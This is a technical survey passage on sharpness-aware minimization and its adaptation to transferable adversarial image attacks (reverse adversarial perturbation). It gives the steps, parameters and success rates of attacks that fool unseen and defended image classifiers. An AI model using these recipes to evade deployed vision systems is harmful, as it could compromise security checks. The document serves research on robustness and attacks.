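1. The loss is 0.04 and the gradient is $(0.32,\,0.60)$, with length 0.68.
2. Scaling the gradient to length 0.17 gives $\hat v=(0.08,\,0.15)$, so the perturbed weights are $(1.58,\,0.95)$. The loss there is 0.251, well above the 0.156 that the linear approximation predicts.
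3. The gradient at the perturbed weights is $(0.952,\,1.583)$.
4. Subtracting 0.05 times this gradient from the original weights gives $(1.452,\,0.721)$, where the loss is 0.002.

An ordinary gradient step with the same learning rate would reach $(1.484,\,0.770)$. SAM goes further because the gradient is larger at the perturbed weights, and in a slightly different direction. The quantity $w_1^2-w_2^2$ starts at 1.610 and is zero at the flattest minimum, $(1,1)$. The SAM step lowers it to 1.590, while an ordinary step of the same length lowers it to 1.605.

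Over many steps this small drift adds up. Si and Yun (2023), in *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*, plotted the path for this loss. Gradient descent stops near the point where it first reaches the valley of minima, but SAM continues along the valley towards $(1,1)$. It keeps moving because the perturbation always has length $\rho$, however small the gradient becomes. In a variant that uses $\rho g$ without normalising $g$, the perturbation shrinks towards zero near the valley, so the path ends much as it does for gradient descent.

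The perturbation's fixed length $\rho$ can keep SAM from reaching the optimum. Si and Yun proved that when SAM estimates gradients from batches, it may get only to within an error of order $\rho^2$ of the optimum, and they constructed losses for which SAM can do no better.

### Training results

Foret and colleagues trained a WideResNet, a convolutional network with wide layers, on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). SAM cut its test error from 18.8% to 16.5%, averaged over five runs. Since each SAM step takes two gradient evaluations, they also let the runs without SAM continue for twice as many epochs and reported the better of the two scores. Using a tenth of the training data, they compared six values of $\rho$ and chose 0.1 for this network. A value of 0.05 gave the same error, and they recommend it as a default.

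The gain was smaller when other methods already limited overfitting. With basic data augmentation, sharpness-aware minimisation reduced the error of a PyramidNet, another convolutional design, from 19.7% to 14.6%. With strong augmentation and a further regularisation method, it reduced the error only from 10.6% to 10.3%, then the best published result without extra data.

On ImageNet they trained three residual networks of increasing depth, with these error rates in per cent:

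| Network | Ordinary, 100 epochs | Ordinary, 200 | Ordinary, 400 | SAM, 100 epochs | SAM, 200 | SAM, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.9 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 22.5 | 21.4 | 20.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 21.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 19.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 20.4 | 20.3 | 20.9 | 19.2 | 18.5 | 18.4 |

SAM takes about twice the compute per epoch, so a fair comparison is with an ordinary run of twice as many epochs. For ResNet-50, SAM then brings no benefit at 100 epochs (22.5% error, against 22.3% for 200 ordinary epochs), but it does at 200 (21.4%, against 22.3% for 400). The deeper networks gain in both comparisons. They also overfit between 200 and 400 epochs of ordinary training but continue to improve with SAM.

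SAM helped most when many training labels were wrong. With 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomly changed, SAM raised accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 48.2% to 90.5%. Foret and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM.

When Foret and colleagues kept the second-order terms that SAM drops, test error on CIFAR-10 unexpectedly rose. They had no explanation for this. The updates with and without those terms pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training and diverged near the end. When they solved the inner problem more accurately, with five gradient steps instead of one, test error stayed at 2.77% on CIFAR-10 and fell only from 16.72% to 16.60% on CIFAR-100. If SAM works by lowering the worst nearby loss, a better estimate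 of that loss should have helped more.

SAM's two gradient evaluations also have to run one after the other, because the first determines the point at which the second is computed. Xie, Pethick and Cevher (2024) avoided this in *SAMPa* by computing the perturbation from a gradient at an auxiliary point, so that two processors can compute gradients at the same time. They found that both gradients must come from the same batch of examples, or SAM may do worse than ordinary training.

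### Adaptive SAM

SAM measures sharpness in a ball of fixed radius, so the rescaling objection applies to it. In the two-weight example, SAM's drift towards $(1,1)$ cannot improve generalisation.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, changed the shape of the neighbourhood so that large weights may move further than small ones. Let $T_w$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $|w_1|,\dots,|w_k|$. Adaptive sharpness is

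$$\max_{\|T_w^{-1}v\|_2\le\rho}L(w+v)-L(w)$$

Dividing each $v_i$ by $|w_i|$ turns it into a proportional change, so rescaling does not affect this measure. Linearising as before gives the perturbation

$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{T_w^2\,g}{\|T_w\,g\|_2}$$

At $(1.5,\,0.8)$ with $\rho=0.17$, the adaptive perturbation is $(0.180,\,0.096)$, which increases both weights by 12%. Ordinary SAM moved the smaller weight by 0.15 and the larger by 0.08. The adaptive perturbation also removes the extra drift towards $(1,1)$. In practice, Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to $T_w$ for stability and offer a version that uses one scale for each convolutional filter.

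The adaptive SAM paper compared ordinary and adaptive sharpness across networks that differed in batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout. The rank correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness. When only dropout varied, however, the correlation was 0.102 for ordinary sharpness and −0.092 for adaptive sharpness. Training with adaptive SAM consistently improved results in the paper's tests on image classification and machine translation.

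### Sharpness over small groups of examples

The SAM that Foret and colleagues ran differs from the one in their theorem. They split each batch of 256 images over eight processors, and each processor found the worst perturbation for its own 32 images before they averaged the gradients. With $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$ and groups $S$ of $m$ examples, this amounts to

$$\min_w\sum_{|S|=m}\;\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}\;\sum_{i\in S}\ell_i(w+v)$$

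"Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization" defines $m$-sharpness as the sharpness measured when each group of $m$ training examples has its own perturbation. The paper's theorem covers the case $m=n$, where all $n$ examples in the training set share one perturbation. In its experiments, training with smaller groups tended to produce networks that generalised better, and $m$-sharpness predicted the generalisation gap better when $m$ was small.

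In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) found that computing a separate perturbation for each small group of training examples is essential. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with no weight perturbations, random perturbations, one worst-case perturbation for the whole training set, or a separate worst-case perturbation for each group of 128 examples. Only the last method lowered test error substantially.

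This undermines the theoretical case for SAM. An average over random noise is smaller than a maximum over the whole training set, which is smaller than the average of separate maxima over small groups. The same proof therefore gives the tightest bound for random noise, which barely helped, and the loosest for the small-group version, the only one that works well.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion ruled out two simple explanations for the benefit of small groups. One was that the single gradient step solves the inner problem more accurately for smaller groups. It does, but taking ten steps instead of one did not noticeably lower test error. The other involved batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using statistics from each group. Small groups still helped when the researchers replaced batch normalisation with a method that ignores the other examples in the group.

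The number of examples that share a perturbation also affects which kind of sharpness SAM reduces. According to *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022), SAM reduces curvature in the most sharply curved direction when it uses a single perturbation for all the data, and reduces the average curvature over all directions when it uses a separate perturbation for each example.

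An attacker who perturbs one image using one surrogate has a single loss to maximise and nothing to divide into small groups. If SAM's success depends on such groups, it gives less reason to expect the same idea to work on pixels.

### Does flatness explain the improvement?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found flatter minima that generalise worse. SAM with batches of 1,024 reached a flatter minimum than ordinary training with batches of 128, but its test error was higher, at 6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100. They measured sharpness over groups of 128 examples at several radii, and no radius gave a ranking of the networks that fully matched their ranking by test error. At the same batch size, however, SAM reached a flatter minimum than ordinary training and had a lower test error.

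They also tried SAM without dividing the gradient by its length, and retuned $\rho$ for it. Test error on CIFAR-10 was 4.75% for ordinary training, 3.94% for standard SAM and 4.15% for this variant. On CIFAR-100 the two versions of SAM were almost equal. The variant gave most of the improvement even though, in the two-weight example, only standard SAM moves along the valley to the flattest point. That movement is therefore probably not the main source of the improvement in real networks.

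Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on larger and newer networks. They looked for a correlation with test error or, failing that, for evidence that the flattest networks reliably do well. They found neither:

- Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative, so in some comparisons flatter networks made more errors.
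- Across 72 versions of CLIP, a pretrained image model, fine-tuned on ImageNet, sharpness did not predict which had the lowest ImageNet error. On sketches and other unusual images, flatter versions consistently did worse.
- Across 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

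The newer architectures were only part of the cause. Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 residual networks on CIFAR-10, a setting close to the one where Jiang and colleagues had found sharpness useful. Among networks trained with the same data augmentation, sharper ones had higher test error, but across all 200 the correlation was only 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with another.

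Higher learning rates did lead to flatter networks. A high rate can help a network trained from scratch, but in fine-tuning it can destroy the network's existing useful features. This would explain why flatter versions of CLIP did worse on unusual images. Many earlier studies varied the learning rate or batch size, so sharpness may have predicted generalisation in those studies because it reflected these settings.

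These comparisons between finished networks show that one cannot pick the better of two by measuring their sharpness, but SAM could still help by making a given network flatter than it would otherwise have been.

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, looked at the flattest solutions in a problem simple enough for proofs. Each input is a list of $d$ values, all 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and used SAM with batches of one example to train networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Small changes to the network changed the answer:

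| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Without bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| With bias terms | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Wen and colleagues proved that a network with biases (constants added to each unit's input) can memorise the training set, be as flat as any exact solution, and still be wrong on every input it has not seen. It memorises by giving each training example its own hidden unit, which stays off for every other training example. With 30 input values and 100 training examples, this network fails on all but 100 of about a billion possible inputs, while another equally flat solution gets every input right.

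The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the usual account of SAM. There too, some of the flattest solutions fail to generalise, yet SAM finds one that does. Minimising sharpness cannot explain this, so some other property of the algorithm must be responsible.

### Other explanations

The path that SAM takes during training may matter more than the sharpness of the solution it reaches. Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied this in diagonal linear networks, which make linear predictions but build each coefficient from products of weights. The task had more inputs than examples, and only a few inputs mattered. Many sets of weights fit such data exactly. At an exact fit every example's gradient is zero, so SAM without normalisation applies no perturbation and leaves the weights unchanged. Any advantage over ordinary training must therefore come from the path SAM takes to reach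 that fit.

In these networks, the scale $\alpha$ of the initial weights determines which exact fit gradient descent reaches, and a small scale leads to fits that use few inputs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that SAM acts like a smaller starting scale, roughly

$$\alpha_{\text{SAM}}\approx\alpha\,e^{-\rho\Delta}$$

with $\alpha$ and $\Delta$ holding one entry for each of $d$ inputs. With a separate perturbation for every example, the entries of $\Delta$ typically add up to about $d$ times the training loss accumulated over the whole run. With a single perturbation for all $n$ examples, the total is about $n$ times smaller. This accounts for the benefit of small groups without mentioning flatness, though only in a very simple model.

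Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, proved that SAM can generalise better than SGD when training a two-layer convolutional network with ReLU units. Each artificial image in their analysis contains one patch that indicates the label, and the other patches are noise. Both methods fit the training data, but SGD generalises only if the informative patch has a strength of at least about $d^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the number of values in a patch. For SAM, the required strength hardly grows with $d$. SAM's advantage arises early in training, when it stops the network from learning the noise. They also argued that explanations based on the Hessian cannot cover such networks, because ReLU puts kinks in the loss surface.

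Experiments on deeper networks suggest instead that SAM matters most near the end of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a network trained on CIFAR-100 gained nothing from SAM if they switched back to ordinary training within the first 70% of epochs. Using SAM for only roughly the last 10% clearly lowered test error, and on CIFAR-10 the weights stayed in the same basin of low loss. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (2024) makes the same claim in its title. The two accounts may describe different effects, since the proof concerns a small network trained on artificial data.

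Two theoretical papers from 2026 study which solutions SAM tends to reach. *Minor First, Major Last* considers the effect of network depth, and *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* analyses SAM's bias towards flat minima in terms of which minima are stable under its updates.

### The gradient approximation re-examined

In *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Chen and Zhou (2026) questioned a step that most accounts take for granted, in which SAM computes a gradient at one point and applies it at another. If the points were far apart, the gradient would carry almost no information about the loss near the current weights, so it is not obvious why the method works.

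Their answer is that the second gradient gives a better idea of where the nearby loss is highest. If the loss is approximately quadratic, the gradient at the perturbed weights is

$$g_1\approx g+\rho\,\frac{Hg}{\|g\|}$$

Multiplying by the Hessian $H$ stretches a vector most along the directions of greatest curvature, so $g_1$ points more towards them than $g$ does. Chen and Zhou proved that when all the curvature is positive, the loss beyond a certain distance from the current weights is higher in the direction of $g_1$ than in the direction of $g$. Stepping opposite to $g_1$ therefore moves the weights more directly away from the nearby peak. They also proved that some other combination of the two gradients points to an even higher loss, so SAM's direction is better than the ordinary one but not the best available.

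The same reasoning suggests why extra steps in the inner problem do little to improve accuracy. A path of several steps can curve, so the gradient at its end may be a poor direction for updating the weights at its start. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 reached 80.93% accuracy with one inner step and 80.65% with four.

Their alternative, XSAM, measures the loss in several directions and moves the weights away from the direction where it is highest. It searches only the plane that contains the final gradient and the displacement from the original weights, usually with 20 to 40 trial points. The best angle changes slowly, so one search per epoch is enough, and training the ResNet-18 took 2.43 hours instead of 2.40. Accuracy rose to 81.27% with one inner step and 81.37% with four. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it rose from 77.04% to 77.22%.

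These gains are small, and XSAM has an extra radius to tune, but the gains weaken one argument against the flatness explanation. Foret and colleagues, and later Andriushchenko and Flammarion, had found that a more accurate inner search barely helped, which suggested that the worst nearby loss was not what mattered. Chen and Zhou's results suggest that the extra search steps did produce useful information, but that it was lost because SAM applies the gradient in the wrong place.

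## From weights to pixels: reverse adversarial perturbation, 2022

An attacker can apply SAM's two-level search to an image by holding the weights fixed and perturbing the pixels instead. Qin and colleagues published such an attack, reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), in 2022. When they added it to six standard attacks, success on unseen networks rose by 6 to 16 percentage points on average. The evidence that flatness caused the rise is weaker, partly because RAP worked best with a neighbourhood about as large as the perturbation budget.

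### The change of variables

SAM solves

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|e\|_2\le\rho}\;L(w+e)$$

and RAP solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\rho}\;J(x+\delta+n,\,y)$$

The parts correspond as follows:

| | SAM | RAP |
|---|---|---|
| The outer problem adjusts | the weights $w$ | the perturbation $\delta$ |
| The inner problem adds | a small change $e$ to the weights | a small change $n$ to the pixels |
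| The inner problem makes | the training loss higher | the loss on the true label lower |
| Fixed throughout | the training examples | the surrogate network |
| The result has to work on | new examples | unseen target networks |

SAM's inner search looks for the nearby weights with the highest loss because training aims to lower the loss. An attacker wants to raise the loss on the true label, so RAP's inner search looks for the nearby image with the lowest loss. It does this by adding a second perturbation that undoes as much of the attack as it can, which is why Qin and colleagues call it "reverse". The outer step then strengthens the attack at that point. If the loss is high even there, it is high everywhere within $\rho$ of the adversarial example, which is then a flat maximum.

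Qin and colleagues formulated the problem so that the attacker minimises a loss, which gives it the same min-max form as SAM, although they do not cite SAM. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) uses the max-min form above.

### What the analogy loses

SAM's bound on test error depends on having many independent training examples. In the attack, surrogates take the place of examples. The bound's complexity term divides by the number of surrogates minus one, so the bound is undefined for a single surrogate. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended RAP and derived a bound specifically for transfer attacks. For $K$ surrogates, this bound also has $K-1$ in the denominator, so it is undefined when $K=1$.

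Adding surrogates would not fully fix the analogy, because it is unclear what population they come from. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) assumes a probability distribution over network weights and measures an adversarial example by its average loss over that distribution. But in practice, nobody draws target models at random from a known distribution. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-50 surrogate and a vision transformer target. Even if both learned from the same images, their architectures and training differ so much that a bound treating them as draws from one distribution could mislead.

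Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the RAP paper only assumed a link between flatness and transfer, based on a sketch of two loss curves. Ge and colleagues, who proposed a related attack with a gradient norm penalty in 2023, listed the lack of a theoretical link as a limitation of their work.

The layer-rescaling objection to SAM does not apply to sharpness over pixels. Sets of weights that compute the same function give every perturbed image the same loss, so they also have the same sharpness over pixels.

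Rescaling the network's final outputs, by contrast, does change the measured sharpness. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by 10 changes the probabilities but never the predicted label. With two classes, the loss is $\ln(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is the logit of the wrong class minus that of the true one. If $m$ is 2 at the adversarial example and 1 at its worst neighbour, the losses are 2.13 and 1.31, a difference of 0.81. After the multiplication, the losses are 20.0 and 10.0, a difference of 10.0, so the measured sharpness is about twelve times greater.

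This scaling affects RAP less than it affects measurements of sharpness, because RAP's steps use only the sign of the gradient. With two classes, the scaling leaves that sign unchanged. With more classes, it can change the steps because it alters how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient.

### A sharp peak and a flat one

A simpler argument for flat maxima does not require a population of models. Suppose the target's loss surface is the surrogate's shifted sideways by at most $\rho$. The target's loss on the adversarial example then equals the surrogate's loss at some point within $\rho$ of that example. It therefore cannot be lower than the surrogate's minimum loss within that distance, which RAP is designed to maximise.

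An image with a single pixel value $x$ is enough to show when this matters. Let the surrogate's loss be

$$J(x)=\max\big(0,\;\;5-5|x-2|,\;\;4-0.5|x+2|\big)$$

It has a sharp peak of height 5 at $x=2$ and a flat peak of height 4 at $x=-2$. An attacker who looks only at the surrogate prefers the sharp one. If the target's loss has the same shape but lies a little to one side, the two choices give these losses on the target:

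| Sideways shift | Sharp peak, $x=2$ | Flat peak, $x=-2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.95 |
| 0.22 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |

The flat peak gives the attacker a higher loss only when the shift exceeds about 0.22, so the sharp peak is better against a very similar target. The radius $\rho$ is in effect a guess about how much the models differ. With $\rho=0.1$, the lowest loss within that radius is still higher at the sharp peak (4.5 against 3.95), and with $\rho=0.5$ it is higher at the flat one.

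Even when the flat peak is better, the attack may not reach it. Suppose the clean image is at $x=5$, where the loss is 0.5. Gradient ascent moves left from there and stops at the sharp peak. With $\rho=0.5$, the worst nearby loss also has a local maximum at $x=2$, so an attack that maximises the worst nearby loss can stop there too. With $\rho=1$, that local maximum disappears, and the worst nearby loss rises or stays level all the way to $x=-2$. The radius may therefore need to be larger than the expected difference between the models.

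The example also assumes that the target has a flat peak in the same place. If its only peak were the sharp one, shifted by 0.5, the sharp choice would still give a loss of 2.5 and the flat choice would give 0. A wide peak on the surrogate does not by itself show that other networks share it. The best reason to expect them to share it is Wu and colleagues' argument that accurate networks agree on the broad shape of the loss and differ in its fine detail. A higher loss on the target raises the success rate only if it changes the predicted label.

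### The algorithm

RAP adds an inner search to an existing iterative attack. For an untargeted attack based on I-FGSM, it works as follows:

1. Start from the clean image.
2. For about the first 100 steps, run the ordinary attack.
3. Begin every later step with the inner search. Set $n=0$, then repeat $T$ times:
$$n\leftarrow n-\frac{\rho}{T}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_n J(x_t+n,\,y)\big)$$
4. Compute the gradient at the weakened image $x_t+n$, but apply it to $x_t$:
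$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\big\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t+n,\,y)\big)\big\}$$
5. Discard $n$ and return to the inner search, until the attack has taken 400 steps.

Qin and colleagues call this version RAP-LS, for "late start". Plain RAP omits the second item and searches from the beginning. In a targeted attack, both signs reverse and the chosen label replaces the true one. If the underlying attack transforms the image, for instance by random resizing, it does so only in the outer step.

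The tests used the usual perturbation budget of 16, and both $\alpha$ and the inner step size $\rho/T$ were 2. The radius $\rho$ was 12 for untargeted I-FGSM and translation invariance (TI) and 16 for everything else, so there were six or eight inner steps. With eight, each outer step takes nine gradient evaluations instead of one.

RAP takes several inner steps where SAM normally takes one, but like SAM it computes the gradient at one point and applies it at another. Chen and Zhou's doubts about this practice in SAM should apply to RAP too, since the two points are images that can differ by 16 in every pixel value.

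The large radius causes a more basic problem. When $\rho$ equals the perturbation budget, the neighbourhood of any adversarial example contains the clean image, because choosing $n=-\delta$ removes the perturbation. The lowest loss in the neighbourhood therefore can't exceed the loss on the clean image, whatever $\delta$ is. With a radius of 12, the neighbourhood still contains an image that differs from the clean one by at most 4 in any pixel. If the surrogate classifies such images correctly, no flat maximum of this size exists. RAP still improves transfer, so it must do so without solving the stated problem exactly. Its inner search takes a few steps downhill and usually ends somewhere other than the clean image, so the benefit must come from the gradients at those points.

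To check whether RAP leads to flatter regions, Qin and colleagues moved each adversarial image along 20 random directions and plotted the average change in loss on the surrogate, a ResNet-50. The surface was flatter with RAP for each of four underlying attacks. But a random direction in a space of hundreds of thousands of pixel values is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so these plots are weak evidence about the worst nearby loss.

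### Untargeted attacks

The main experiments used 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images and four networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, each serving in turn as the surrogate for the other three. Qin and colleagues ran every attack for 400 steps and averaged the results over three random seeds. These are the success rates in per cent for two of the twelve pairs:

| Underlying attack | ResNet-50 to Inception-v3: alone | with RAP | with RAP-LS | VGG-16 to ResNet-50: alone | with RAP | with RAP-LS |
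|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 34.6 | 57.0 | 57.2 | 53.7 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 50.3 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 62.5 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| TI | 45.5 | 66.1 | 67.0 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| DI | 57.7 | 82.9 | 85.0 | 72.2 | 86.0 | 88.8 |
| SI | 65.9 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 80.0 | 92.7 | 94.7 |
| Admix | 77.7 | 87.4 | 92.6 | 87.3 | 94.6 | 96.8 |
| MI, TI and DI combined | 85.7 | 96.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 | 97.2 | 97.7 |

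When attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, RAP raised I-FGSM's success rate by 22.4 percentage points and MI-FGSM's by 25.6. The gains in the table are smaller for the strongest attacks, which leave less room for improvement. For example, DI alone already succeeded 99.0% of the time from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, so RAP could add at most one point.

The extra outer steps do not explain the improvement. In transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, MI-FGSM's score fell from 53.2% after ten steps to 50.3% after 400 when used alone, but rose from 26.2% to 75.9% over the same steps with RAP.

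RAP failed most clearly when I-FGSM was used with VGG-16 as the surrogate. It lowered the success rate on ResNet-50 from 53.7% to 53.0%, and raised it only from 49.1% to 50.6% on DenseNet-121 and from 22.0% to 24.7% on Inception-v3. More steps would probably not have helped on ResNet-50, since the rate with RAP had been level since step 200. The surrogate alone cannot be the cause, because RAP raised success by 12 to 14 points with the same surrogate when momentum was added. Qin and colleagues do not explain this case.

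### Targeted attacks

Without RAP, the six standard attacks mostly transferred poorly when they had to produce a chosen label. MI-FGSM attacks built on ResNet-50 made DenseNet-121 output the chosen label 6.3% of the time without RAP, 17.5% with RAP, and 29.6% with RAP and the late start. I-FGSM's success rate from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 stayed below 1% in all three versions.

The combined attacks did much better:

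| Underlying attack, from ResNet-50 | To DenseNet-121: alone | with RAP | with RAP-LS | To Inception-v3: alone | with RAP | with RAP-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI, TI and DI | 74.9 | 78.2 | 88.5 | 10.9 | 28.3 | 33.2 |
| MI, TI, DI and SI | 86.3 | 88.4 | 93.3 | 38.1 | 51.8 | 58.0 |
| MI, TI, DI and Admix | 91.4 | 89.4 | 93.6 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 64.1 |

Over all twelve pairs, RAP-LS raised the averages for these three combinations by 14.2, 11.8 and 9.3 points. Without the late start, RAP sometimes made the results worse. It lowered the Admix combination from 91.4% to 89.4% on DenseNet-121, from 79.9% to 79.0% on VGG-16, and from 48.0% to 45.1% when VGG-16 was the surrogate and DenseNet-121 the target.

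RAP's gain also depended on the loss function. The table uses a loss based on the logit of the chosen class, which earlier work had found better than cross-entropy for targeted attacks. With cross-entropy, the combination of MI, TI and DI reached 45.5% on DenseNet-121, and adding plain RAP raised this to 78.3%. With the logit loss, the same combination reached 74.9% without RAP and 78.2% with it. Changing the loss function therefore gave most of the improvement that RAP did on DenseNet-121, which is hard to explain if RAP's advantage came only from flatness. The two changes overlapped less on Inception-v3, where RAP added about 17 points with either loss.

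How RAP-LS compares with TTP, an attack that trains a separate image generator for each target class, depends on the methods RAP-LS is combined with. TTP reached a 40.3% success rate on Inception-v3 in a test with ten target classes. Adding RAP-LS to the combination of MI, TI, DI and SI raised its success rate from 41.3%, about the same as TTP, to 59.3%. With only MI, TI and DI, RAP-LS raised the rate from 12.7% to 35.4%, still below TTP.

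### Vision transformers and defended networks

The sketch that motivated RAP shows one network whose weights change slightly. Transfer from a ResNet-50 surrogate to the vision transformer ViT-B/16 is a much harder test. Adding RAP-LS to the combination of MI, TI and DI raised untargeted success from 27.9% to 42.7% and targeted success from 0.4% to 1.7%. For the combination with Admix, untargeted success rose from 45.5% to 60.2% and targeted success from 3.3% to 7.4%.

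When Qin and colleagues averaged the logits of all four surrogate networks, adding RAP-LS to the combination of MI, TI and DI raised untargeted success against the transformer from 46.2% to 73.2%. This 27-point gain was larger than the 15 points RAP added with one surrogate. Targeted success with four surrogates rose from 2.8% to 12.7%.

In that experiment, the four surrogate networks shared one inner perturbation. Zheng and colleagues later gave each surrogate its own perturbation, much as SAM works better when each small group of examples has its own perturbation of the weights.

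Results on defended networks varied widely. Qin and colleagues attacked four ordinary networks at once, again with MI, TI and DI:

| Defence | Alone | With RAP-LS |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarially trained | 50.9 | 72.3 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained with a limit on the total size of the perturbation | 42.5 | 59.5 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained with a limit of 4 per pixel | 32.4 | 34.4 |
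| ResNet-152 with feature denoising, adversarially trained with a limit of 16 per pixel | 44.1 | 44.4 |

Feature denoising adds layers that average the network's internal features across the image. Qin and colleagues suggest that this smooths the decision boundary and makes it harder for the attack to escape a poor solution. They also suspected that the perturbation budget was too small, since this network had trained against perturbations as large as those in the test. At a budget of 20, RAP-LS raised the success rate from 48.3% to 50.7%, a gain of 2.4 points, compared with 0.3 at the original budget. That gives some support to the second explanation, but the gain is still far below the 21 points on the ensemble-trained network. RAP-LS also added less than a point on average when a separate network cleaned the images before an adversarially trained model classified them.

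### Radius, inner steps and late start

Qin and colleagues ran targeted attacks from ResNet-50 with radii of 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 to see which parts of RAP mattered. Larger radii were generally more successful, though the improvement slowed at the largest values on Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. They concluded that 12 or 16 works well in most cases.

At a fixed radius, more inner steps also helped, which suggests that the direction of the inner perturbation matters as well as its size. In SAM, by contrast, a more thorough inner search barely changed test accuracy. One reason may be that reverse adversarial perturbation searches over a larger distance. Over a radius of 16, the gradient can change direction many times, so one large step is a poor guide to where the loss is lowest. But the radii that worked best put the clean image inside or close to the neighbourhood, so a better search cannot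 keep helping indefinitely if the aim is to keep the lowest nearby loss high.

They tested starting the search for a flat region at steps 25, 50, 100, 150 and 200. Starting later usually helped more, up to about step 100, after which further delay made little difference. They argue that the image barely fools even the surrogate at first, so searching for a flat region is wasteful until the attack has reached a high loss.

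Results after only a few steps fit this explanation. In transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, MI-FGSM scored 87.3% after ten steps without RAP and 45.2% with it. After 400 steps, it scored 85.8% without RAP and 95.0% with it. Transfer attacks are usually tested for ten steps, which in this case would have made RAP look harmful. The exceptions were attacks that average gradients over several copies of the image. In transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, RAP already improved the scores of both SI and Admix after ten steps.

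### Worst neighbours and random neighbours

RAP looks for the worst nearby image, while the variance-tuned attack (VMI) uses the average gradient of random neighbours. Comparing them gives some idea of whether the worst case matters. Qin and colleagues added each to the combination of MI, TI and DI and ran targeted attacks from ResNet-50. They also tried expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over ten random resizings at every step:

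| Added to MI, TI and DI | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9 | 62.8 | 10.9 |
| EOT | 76.9 | 66.9 | 11.2 |
| Variance tuning | 82.5 | 71.9 | 21.6 |
| RAP | 78.2 | 72.9 | 28.3 |
| RAP and EOT | 86.1 | 79.5 | 32.8 |
| RAP-LS | 88.5 | 81.5 | 33.2 |

Random neighbours gave a large part of the improvement. Variance tuning beat plain RAP on DenseNet-121 and came close on VGG-16, but was clearly behind on Inception-v3. It beat plain RAP on three of the twelve surrogate-target pairs and lost to RAP-LS on all twelve. The worst-case search therefore seems to add something, but much of its lead depends on the late start, which Qin and colleagues did not try with variance tuning.

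RAP also worked well with ghost networks, which vary the surrogate instead of the image. They randomly rescale a ResNet's skip connections, the paths that carry a layer's input past it, so that each step uses a slightly different network. Adding ghost networks to the same combination raised targeted success on Inception-v3 from 10.9% to 24.9%, and adding RAP-LS as well raised it to 49.7%. The two methods together did much better than either alone, so perturbing the pixels probably does more than reproduce the effect of small changes to the network.

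### STAR: the same search in a style-based attack

*STAR* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses RAP in an attack that repaints a photograph in the style of an artwork. Such attacks usually change colours and textures visibly and try to keep the picture natural-looking instead of limiting the change to each pixel, though Luo and colleagues also report a limit of 16 per pixel. STAR minimises a weighted sum of five losses. Four keep the photograph's content and edges, match the artwork's style and keep the image smooth. The fifth is an adversarial loss that includes RAP's inner search, which runs for 40 steps.

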